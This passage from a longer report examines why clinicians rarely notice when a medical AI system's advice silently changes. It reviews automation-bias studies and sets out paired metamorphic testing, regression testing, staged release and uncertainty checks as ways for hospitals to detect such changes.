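Hospitals and regulators count on a person to catch a faulty output before it harms a patient. Under the EU's AI Act, people are supposed to oversee high-risk systems and accept or reject their outputs, as *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) points out. The clinician who reads the draft reply to the dizzy patient has this role. She can reject "You should wait" if she knows it is wrong, but nothing on her screen shows that last week's version would have written "You should call us today".

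### One answer and nothing to compare it with

Suppose 200 clinicians each handle 10 cases a week with the same system, and an update flips 3% of its recommendations. Each week, 60 of the 2,000 patients get different advice. Each clinician sees such a case about once every three weeks, and cannot see what the old version would have recommended.

A single clinician would not learn much from counting errors. If the system was already wrong in 10% of cases and all 60 flips are harmful, a clinician who spotted every error would find about five errors in four weeks, up from four. Chance alone often moves such a count by two. Across the hospital, the weekly total would rise from 200 to 260, far more than chance would explain, but someone would have to collect that total to see the increase.

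Patients are even less able than clinicians to notice a problem, because most send one message, get one reply and have no medical training. Two people who described the same dizziness in different words would have to compare replies to find out that the wording changed the answer.

### Wrong advice reads as well as right advice

A language model writes a flipped answer as fluently as any other, so grammar and tone don't reveal the change. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". It makes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, harder to resist.

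*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% in the unaltered group and 73.3% in the group given errors. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

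Those averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group got only about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right on the three altered ones. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the trial measures the effect of the errors but cannot show whether physicians would do better without the model.

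A citation can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

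These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see a source as supporting the answer. Trusting the citations was generally reasonable, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But a supporting citation gives little protection in the rare case where the answer is still wrong.

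### A missing alert leaves nothing to inspect

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

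A silent output change can easily cause an omission. If a patient's sepsis score falls just below the alert threshold, the nurse sees the same screen as for a patient who is not at risk. In a hospital with 500 patients and 20 alerts, staff can check the alerts by examining 20 people, but to find missing alerts they would have to examine the other 480.

Gaps in a text are hard to see for the same reason. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers still found omissions difficult to spot, because they had to recognise what was absent. Missing alerts are harder to notice, because a clinician editing a note can usually compare it with their memory of the conversation but has no such memory to compare with when an alert fails to appear.

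### Differences between patients hide changes in the system

If an AI system gives two dizzy patients different advice in the same week, the clinician can attribute the difference to their ages, other medicines or doses, and she will often be right. Because every case differs, no single surprising answer proves that the system has changed. She would have to notice a pattern across many patients.

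Vinas and colleagues tested whether physicians notice such a pattern when they can see the outcomes. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one with a new drug, and then learned whether that patient recovered. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

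They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct figure for both was 50. Their own treatment choices had helped make the labels look true. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug.

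In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 and 47.2. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. The researchers acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients or the disease, and they had some reason to defer to a system they assumed somebody had validated. In a real clinic they would know more about each patient, but they would also see outcomes later, less completely, and mixed in with many other conditions.

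A deteriorating system can escape notice in a similar way. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants 40 recorded heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal. About three in eight participants were final-year medical students and the rest were physicians. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered the accuracy of its advice every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

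The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. In the last block the advice was always wrong, so they sided with it 42% of the time, no doubt sometimes because they had misheard the recording themselves. Their average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without a prompt, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. The advice's reliability collapsed within one sitting, which is a much less subtle change than a 3% flip rate spread over months.

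### Experience, training and explanations

Radiologists faced this problem before language models existed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that wrong prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label, so part of the problem is deference to advice in general.

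The clearest estimate of the effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
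|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy. In the heart-sound study, experience made no difference. General training in AI does not remove the effect either, since it appeared in the 2025 trial even though every physician had received such training. Training may still have reduced the loss, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

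Showing clinicians explanations of a model's output has had mixed results. In a study of about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants, showing how a biased model had reached its prediction did not undo the harm it did to their diagnoses, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and they did not remove the model's mistakes.

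| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no help | Agreed with its right diagnoses | Agreed with its wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

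The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists agreed with wrong answers less often when shown the reasoning than when shown the ranked list, but about as often as when shown a bare diagnosis. Much of the gain seems to have come from the model being more accurate and physicians accepting its right answers more often. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect.

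Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice may reduce deference in some tasks, but a hospital cannot rely on it to expose a failing system. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI recommendation first. However, Schlicker and colleagues randomised the order and found no overall benefit from deciding first. In the last block, those who had decided first did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. Their unaided answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so they were giving up correct answers. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer.

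The 96% figure may have contributed, because it gave participants who kept disagreeing with the system a reason to doubt themselves. It described the system before the fault, as any accuracy figure from an old validation study would. A rating for the case at hand seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested both additions together, it cannot show which of them helped.

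### Errors that clinicians do catch

Physicians can often catch a model's errors. In the dermatology study, they rejected the model's wrong advice in 31 of the 48 decisions where their own first answer had been right. After seeing the model's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that rise may have come from having a second look at the question.

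The apparent size of the problem depends on which decisions are counted. The 23 spoiled answers are 3% of all 736 decisions, but physicians abandoned a right answer in 35% of the 48 decisions where wrong advice contradicted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a rate of about 7% for pathology experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. Wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements in 560, and right advice corrected 29. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the errors larger.

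There is less evidence from routine care, but it is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined physicians' notes in a real-world randomised trial. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who had not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But a test for a general shift could miss wrong suggestions if physicians adopted them in only three cases out of a hundred. Clinicians can also trust AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten, but also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a few errors.

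Clinicians are best placed to catch an error when they have evidence that the system lacks. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, whose hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The protocol called for intravenous fluids, but Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and realised that her kidneys could not clear the fluid. He refused to give it even after the charge nurse insisted. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. If the system had failed to flag another patient, Hart would have had no order to question.

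### What reviewers can detect and what their reports add

A reviewer can catch an output that conflicts with the chart, the patient's body or firm medical knowledge, and can spot obvious damage like Thai characters in an English sentence. When both versions of an answer are plausible, the reviewer cannot tell that it has flipped. One person working through ten cases a week also cannot measure a flip rate or see that errors have become slightly more common. A signature under each draft therefore shows that somebody read it, but it is weak evidence that the system still behaves as it did when the hospital tested it.

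User reports can reveal some of what individual reviewers miss. If the 200 clinicians recognise one in ten of the 60 changed recommendations as wrong and report half of those, they send three reports a week. Each looks like an isolated mistake to its sender, but someone who receives all three can see that they are similar and began after the same update. User complaints also exposed the Anthropic faults described earlier, which the company's own tests had missed. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to monitor systems at scale and combine the results with clinicians' feedback.

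Staff reports can also show that a tool is not worth having. According to Scientific American, nurses at UC Davis Health in California complained that a wearable sensor sent vague alerts, often about nothing. The hospital dropped it after a pilot of about a year and said the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses could complain because the alerts kept interrupting them. A fault that stops alerts causes no interruptions, so it may even reduce complaints.

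## Paired tests before a system or an update is released

Before release, a hospital can send the system two versions of a message and check whether the outputs are related as they should be, a comparison that clinicians and patients cannot make. Software engineers call this method *metamorphic testing*. It does not require knowing the correct answer to either message, so a hospital can test thousands of messages without asking physicians to answer them all.

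*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose results are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. If the network is large, a tester who gets a length of 34 cannot easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But the shortest route from A to C must be as long as the one from C to A. If the program reports 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, it has a bug, even if nobody knows the true length.

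### Relations that a triage system should satisfy

An *invariance relation* requires the output to stay the same. The patient on new blood pressure tablets might write "I get dizzy when I stand up" or "When I stand up, I get dizzy", and the urgency of the advice should not change. A *directional relation* limits which way the output may change. If the patient adds "I fainted this morning and hit my head", the advice must not become less urgent.

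Testers can take such additions from lists of red flags, which are signs of possible serious illness. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) groups red flags into categories such as dangerous vital signs, suspected stroke or sepsis, and injuries from high falls. As its title indicates, models can give too much weight to the first complaint and too little to what the patient says later, so some directional tests should put the red flag at the end of the message.

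Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built both kinds of relation into CheckList, a method for testing language software. They tried it on commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the classification of 5.6% of airline tweets for Microsoft's service, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. After they added a negative sentence such as "You are lame", Google's score became more positive in 34.6% of cases. These figures exclude changes in probability of 0.1 or less.

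Those services are long out of date, but the method needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on models whose suppliers keep the internals secret. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them on GPT-4 and two open models. About 18% of some 560,000 tests failed. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents the software as an open-source tool and describes this use of metamorphic testing as still underexplored.

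A system can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the pair passed even though the model's answer to the original text was incorrect. To catch such errors, CheckList also includes simple cases with known answers. A hospital needs some of these too, such as a message about crushing chest pain that must lead to emergency care.

Relations can also test risk scores. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes 12 relations for intensive care. One is that a higher lactate level, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, must not lower the predicted risk of death. In a pilot, the researchers tested three heart disease models on 61 patients. All three ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.849 to 0.900. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.)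 Yet when the researchers increased ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, the predicted risk fell in 77% to 87% of patients.

Such a result is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show where the fault is. The models may have learned the wrong direction, as Wu and colleagues conclude, but swapped labels for "disease" and "no disease" in the data could produce the same pattern. Another of their relations requires the score to stay the same when the patient's sex changes. Sex is a risk factor for heart disease, so a model that violates this relation may be right. The researchers plan to have intensive care physicians review each of the 12 relations and to drop or revise any with less than 80% agreement.

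### Building the pairs

The hospital starts with a random sample of real messages, leaving out any that the developers used to tune the prompt. Emergencies are rare in such a sample, so the hospital adds more and reports their results separately. It then makes variants that each differ from the original in one respect, such as spelling, tone or word order. It sends them through the full template, with the chart data, so that the test measures the system people actually use.

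Clinicians who have not seen the outputs then check whether each variant keeps the original meaning. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 60 triage cases in a patient's voice and told it to add and remove nothing. A physician found that eight rewrites had changed the urgency or the content. Four had softened signs of urgency, and one had added "I don't have labs". The researchers replaced all eight.

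Unless someone checks that each variant keeps the original meaning, a test can count a correct response as a failure. If 8 in 60 variants change the meaning and the system rightly changes its advice on half of them, the measured flip rate rises by 6.7 percentage points. Cho and colleagues examined 967 failed tests by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. Bad variants were the most common cause of false alarms. In one, "capital" had become "apitpul", which a human reader might not recognise either.

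Even after careful review, some variants may still change the meaning. Two physicians can disagree about whether "a bit dizzy" is milder than "dizzy", and Gourabathina and colleagues concede that two messages are not necessarily equivalent because doctors give the same yes-or-no advice for both. A hospital can have two clinicians review every variant independently, discard those on which they disagree, and recheck the variants behind any flips. It should also recheck a random sample of the pairs that passed, because rechecking only the flips removes false alarms but misses faulty variants among the other pairs.

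### Measuring the noise floor and running the pairs

To measure the noise floor, the hospital runs each original message at least twice on the unchanged system, with the settings patients will encounter. Some of the reruns should follow a server restart, since a restart alone can change answers. In the earlier example, answers flipped in 3% of reruns and 5% of reworded cases. With those rates, a test of 1,000 cases would put the effect of rewording at about 2 percentage points, give or take 1.7. A more precise figure requires more cases or more reruns.

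Rerunning only the failed pairs takes fewer runs, but it shows only how consistently those pairs fail. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed pairs nine more times. They found that 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times, so most of the failures were not one-offs. But their data cannot give the noise floor for the whole set, because they did not rerun the pairs that had passed, some of which would have failed on another attempt.

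A majority vote over several runs reduces noise, but a patient receives only one draft, so a release test should also count flips between single runs. The noise floor helps explain where flips come from, but testers should not subtract it when judging safety, because a patient wrongly told to wait is at risk whether the cause was a reworded message or random variation between runs.

The output format in the test must also match the product's. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about an asthma emergency, it gave the right urgency in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter from A to D, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In the researchers' larger experiment, with 60 cases, six models scored 84.4% on patient-style messages with a forced letter and 78.7% with free text. A hospital that relies on a multiple-choice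 test before releasing free-text drafts could therefore seriously overestimate or underestimate their accuracy.

With free text, the result can also depend on who labels the answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models independently sort the same answers by level of urgency. Comparing the free-text answers with those to the original structured prompt gave a p-value of 0.0032 with one model's labels and 0.057 with the other's, so only the first difference was significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. Clinicians should therefore label a sample of the drafts themselves, without knowing which version of the message each draft answers.

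### Counting flips by direction and patient group

Flips towards too little care and flips towards too much care can cancel out in an average. If 8% of patients move up one level on a triage scale and 8% move down one level, the mean shift is zero.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, counted the two directions separately. They gave ten open models descriptions of children in an emergency department and asked for an urgency score from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then added one line of context, such as the family's need for an interpreter or how crowded the department was. The prompt told the models to ignore such facts, but the score still changed in 16.02% of pairs for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The rate fell to 5.27% after the researchers trained that model further on triage cases.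 Neither larger models nor medical models were consistently more stable.

The originals had no context line, so some of these changes may have come from adding a line, whatever it said. A neutral addition, such as the date the form was printed, would help separate the effect of adding a line from the effect of its content. Aljohani and colleagues also caution that not every shift means the same thing. A family's income should not affect a child's urgency, but arrival by ambulance may be evidence that the child is sicker.

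Hospitals should report flips separately for groups such as women, older patients and people who write in a second language. This requires a larger sample than an overall figure does. If a test of 1,000 pairs includes only 100 from people writing in a second language and none of those pairs flips, the true rate in that group could still be about 3%.

### What 1,000 pairs can establish

Suppose clinicians have decided the correct yes-or-no answer for 1,000 messages, and the hospital compares the system's answers to the originals with its answers to reworded versions:

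| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 870 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 85 |

Accuracy falls 1.5 percentage points, from 90.0% to 88.5%, but the answer changes in 45 cases, or 4.5%. Of these changes, 30 are harmful and 15 are beneficial.

*McNemar's test* checks whether this imbalance could easily be chance. It ignores the 955 unchanged cases and asks how often 45 flips would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 15 if harmful and beneficial flips were equally likely. With b harmful and c beneficial flips, the statistic is

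(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / 45 = 5.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 5.0 about 2.5% of the time, so this loss is probably real. If there are only a few flips, testers should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the probability as if each flip were a coin toss.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the hospital had treated the two accuracies as coming from separate groups of 1,000 patients, the margin of error on the 1.5-point loss would have been about 2.7 points, too large to rule out chance.

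McNemar's test has a serious limitation as a safety check because it detects only a net change in accuracy. If 30 of 1,000 patients have harmful flips and 30 have beneficial ones, the statistic is zero even though 6% of patients got different advice. The hospital therefore also has to look at the harmful flips on their own. Their rate is 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0% to 4.3%.

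A test can find no flips even when the system has some. If the true flip rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no flips in 300 independent pairs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. In a service that handles 10,000 messages a year, that rate would affect about 100 patients a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

The test pairs must come from different cases. Ten variants of each of 300 messages make 3,000 pairs, but if the system handles one message badly, its output will probably change on several of that message's variants. The tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues produced 720 answers in each of the main formats from 60 cases, so a calculation that treats the answers as independent can overstate the evidence.

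### Setting a release limit

The hospital should set its limit before seeing the results, because people are tempted to find reasons why a nearly finished product is safe enough. The limit depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often staff would catch it, so no formula can supply it. Suppose clinicians decide that at most 2% of cases may flip harmfully. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit, a test of 1,000 pairs may contain no more than 12 harmful flips. The system in the example had 30, so it fails.

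A single limit on the flip rate would count an unnecessary appointment and a missed stroke equally. Clinicians can set a stricter limit for flips towards too little care and investigate every missed emergency, even if the overall rate is acceptable.

The report should also give the number of usable pairs. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of patients' blood pressure in the data to see whether their tests would detect the fault. The abstract reports a shift of 31 to 67 percentage points in the rate of violations. But a filter for impossible values had excluded all 61 patients because their blood pressure was now negative, so the faulty model's "0%" violation rate was based on no tests. The filter did expose the error, but a reader who saw only the 0% could have thought the faulty model had passed every test.

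### Comparing a new version with the old one

The same method can test an update. The hospital runs each message unchanged on the old and new versions, and keeps the set of cases fixed so it can compare each release with the last. Software engineers call this a regression test, a check that an update has not broken something that used to work. The hospital reruns both versions to find their noise floors, then counts harmful flips as before.

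Reports can use different denominators for the rate of harmful flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the number of flips by the number of all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right. If the table above compared two versions of a system, its 30 flips would give a rate of 3.0% by the first method and 3.3% by the second. The gap is wider when the old model is less accurate, so a hospital comparing suppliers should ask each one which denominator it uses.

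An update that improves a model slightly overall can still make many of its answers worse. *MUSCLE* (2024) found harmful flips in updates within the same family of language models, at rates above 60% for some tasks, and found more of them when the overall gain was small. Flips were especially common in summaries, which are measured on a continuous score, so even small losses can count as flips. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to flip rates in triage advice, but the broader pattern is a reason to test even updates that look minor.

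As its title states, the 2026 study found no signal in the old model's answers that predicts, for updates in general, which ones an update will make worse. The hospital therefore can't safely save money by testing only the cases that seem risky, and needs a broad sample that also includes answers that look secure.

An updated system can also answer the original inputs correctly but fail on altered versions that the old system handled. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips. To find them, the hospital has to run both the original messages and the reworded variants on both versions of the system.

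A fixed set of test cases becomes less informative once developers have seen it, because they can adjust the prompt until those cases pass. The hospital can keep some cases secret, replace others regularly and add every failure that staff report. It should also run the test on the servers and in the product that patients will use, since Anthropic's evaluations missed faults in both during 2025 and 2026.

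### Running unseen, then releasing gradually

After a new version passes, the hospital can run it beside the old one on live messages without using its drafts in replies. Engineers call this shadow testing. It covers the real mix of patients, including kinds of message missing from the fixed set. If the hospital handles 2,000 messages a week and the versions disagree on 3% of them, clinicians have 60 pairs of drafts to judge each week. They should not know which version wrote which draft, or they may favour the new one. Both versions can be wrong even when they agree, so clinicians should also check a few of those cases.

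Shadow testing roughly doubles the cost of running the model, and it cannot show how clinicians will respond to the new drafts. A gradual release can show this because some staff use the new version in their work. The hospital might begin with 5% of patients, chosen at random, and expand in stages while keeping the old version ready. Assigning each patient to one version prevents them from getting advice from both during the same illness.

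Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it is a poor way to find faults. If the new version handles 5% of 2,000 weekly messages, it handles 100 a week. If 3% of those flip harmfully, three patients a week get worse advice. If clinicians recognise one in ten such flips and report half of those, as in the earlier example, the hospital would receive about one report every seven weeks. It should therefore keep running the old version in the background on the same 100 messages and have clinicians compare the drafts, and it should not expand the release simply because nobody has complained.

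### Changes that nobody thought to test

Paired tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of, and even experienced teams overlook many. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services they had tested. The team found many new bugs with about 20 tests, even though it already used public benchmarks and its own tests, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. In a separate experiment, people who tested a language model for two hours found an average of 6.2 significant bugs with CheckList's list of topics and templates, compared with 2.2 without them. The researchers acknowledge, however, that passing their tests does not prove a model fair.

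Imagined changes may also be unrealistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classified only 11 of 33 studies as using situations that could plausibly arise in practice, and experts took part in 19. Hospitals can reduce this problem by collecting phrases, spelling mistakes and copied text from their own messages. These examples come from past messages, so they cannot cover a new drug name or a new kind of form.

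With *randomised smoothing*, the defence mentioned earlier, testers don't have to imagine each change, because the guarantee covers every alteration up to a certain size. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the classifier's answer on the clean image.

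Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the guaranteed region is when the noise follows a normal distribution. If σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For pA = 0.9 it gives 1.28, and for pB = 0.1 it gives −1.28. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

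The formula follows from the worst case. Altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the leading label loses votes fastest if its boundary with the runner-up is flat and perpendicular to that direction. With 90% of the copies on the leading label's side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The label keeps its majority until the cloud has moved that far.

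The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The coordinated attack on 10,000 pixels described earlier changed each one by 0.004, so its length is 0.004 × √10,000 = 0.4, which the guarantee covers. A pattern that changed every pixel by 20 brightness levels would have a length of about 7.8, far outside the guaranteed region.

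The noise used for this guarantee may hide the fine detail on which a diagnosis depends, because a standard deviation of 0.5 is very strong for pixels that range from 0 to 1. The software also has to estimate pA from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, a cautious estimate of pA is about 88%, which reduces the radius to about 0.6. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images against alterations with a length below 0.5.

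Smoothing transfers poorly to text because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened. Adding 0.3 to a token's number would produce either no token or an unrelated one. Developers can instead add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, but the distance between those lists is a poor guide to clinical meaning. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" may move the input only a short distance yet have serious consequences, while a harmless rewording can change every position in the sequence. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian smoothing protects only a ball around the input, and that researchers have extended the method to regions of other shapes. However, no simple shape contains all the harmless rewordings of a message and excludes the harmful ones.

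Another option is to make copies of the input, delete or replace random words in each, and take a vote among the system's answers. This can protect against a limited number of changed words. But some copies would lose the "not" in "I have not fainted", and guaranteeing the same advice when any one word changes would be dangerous if that word were "not". The software must also sort free-text replies into a few decisions before it can count votes.

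## Checking single outputs while the system runs

A release test covers only messages that the hospital has already collected. Once the system is running, software can also check each new draft before a clinician sees it, then release it, attach a warning or hold it back. Nobody has yet decided the right answer to a new message, so these checks look for indirect signs of error, such as answers that disagree or a dose above the safe maximum.

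### Running the same message several times

If reruns of the same message give conflicting advice, some of that advice must be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. The software runs the message ten times at a temperature above zero and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised model decides. If p is the share of answers in a group, the *semantic entropy* is

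H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose seven of ten drafts tell the dizzy patient to call today, two say to wait until Thursday, and one says to go to the emergency department. H is then 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If all ten drafts give the same advice, H is 0, even if the wording differs.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method's average AUROC was 0.790, meaning that a random wrong answer had a higher entropy than a random right one 79% of the time. The AUROC for entropy calculated from the exact wording was only 0.691.

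The grouping can go wrong. In one test, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and the software treated them as conflicting. The method also requires a lot of computation. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at ten times the usual generation, plus the comparisons between answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions can take 90 comparisons. Long drafts require even more computation because they contain many separate statements. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

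Recent clinical results are weaker. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.508 to 0.658, where 0.5 is chance. The models answered only 34% to 47% of the questions correctly, and the uncertainty checks tended to work worst where the models were least accurate. Replacing the correct option with "None of the options is correct" made accuracy collapse but hardly raised the measured uncertainty. Uncertainty on the original question helped predict which answers would fail after this change, so it may be more useful for finding fragile answers than for certifying correct ones.

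The probability of the token that names the chosen option did better on these questions and requires only one run. It was among the best measures for 11 of the 12 models, with an AUROC of up to 0.720. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on written medical exam questions. Free text is harder to score. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* rated each generated diagnosis by how improbable its wording was under a model, and separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of only 0.666.

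### Answers that are wrong every time

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat from their training data, and reported an AUROC of 0.58.

A small change in the input can also produce a confident error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. They then put a short introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers. The researchers found this whether they measured certainty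 by token probability, by the margin between the top two tokens or by semantic entropy. The models were fairly small (7 to 27 billion parameters), but the larger version of one model was no less certain of its errors than the smaller one.

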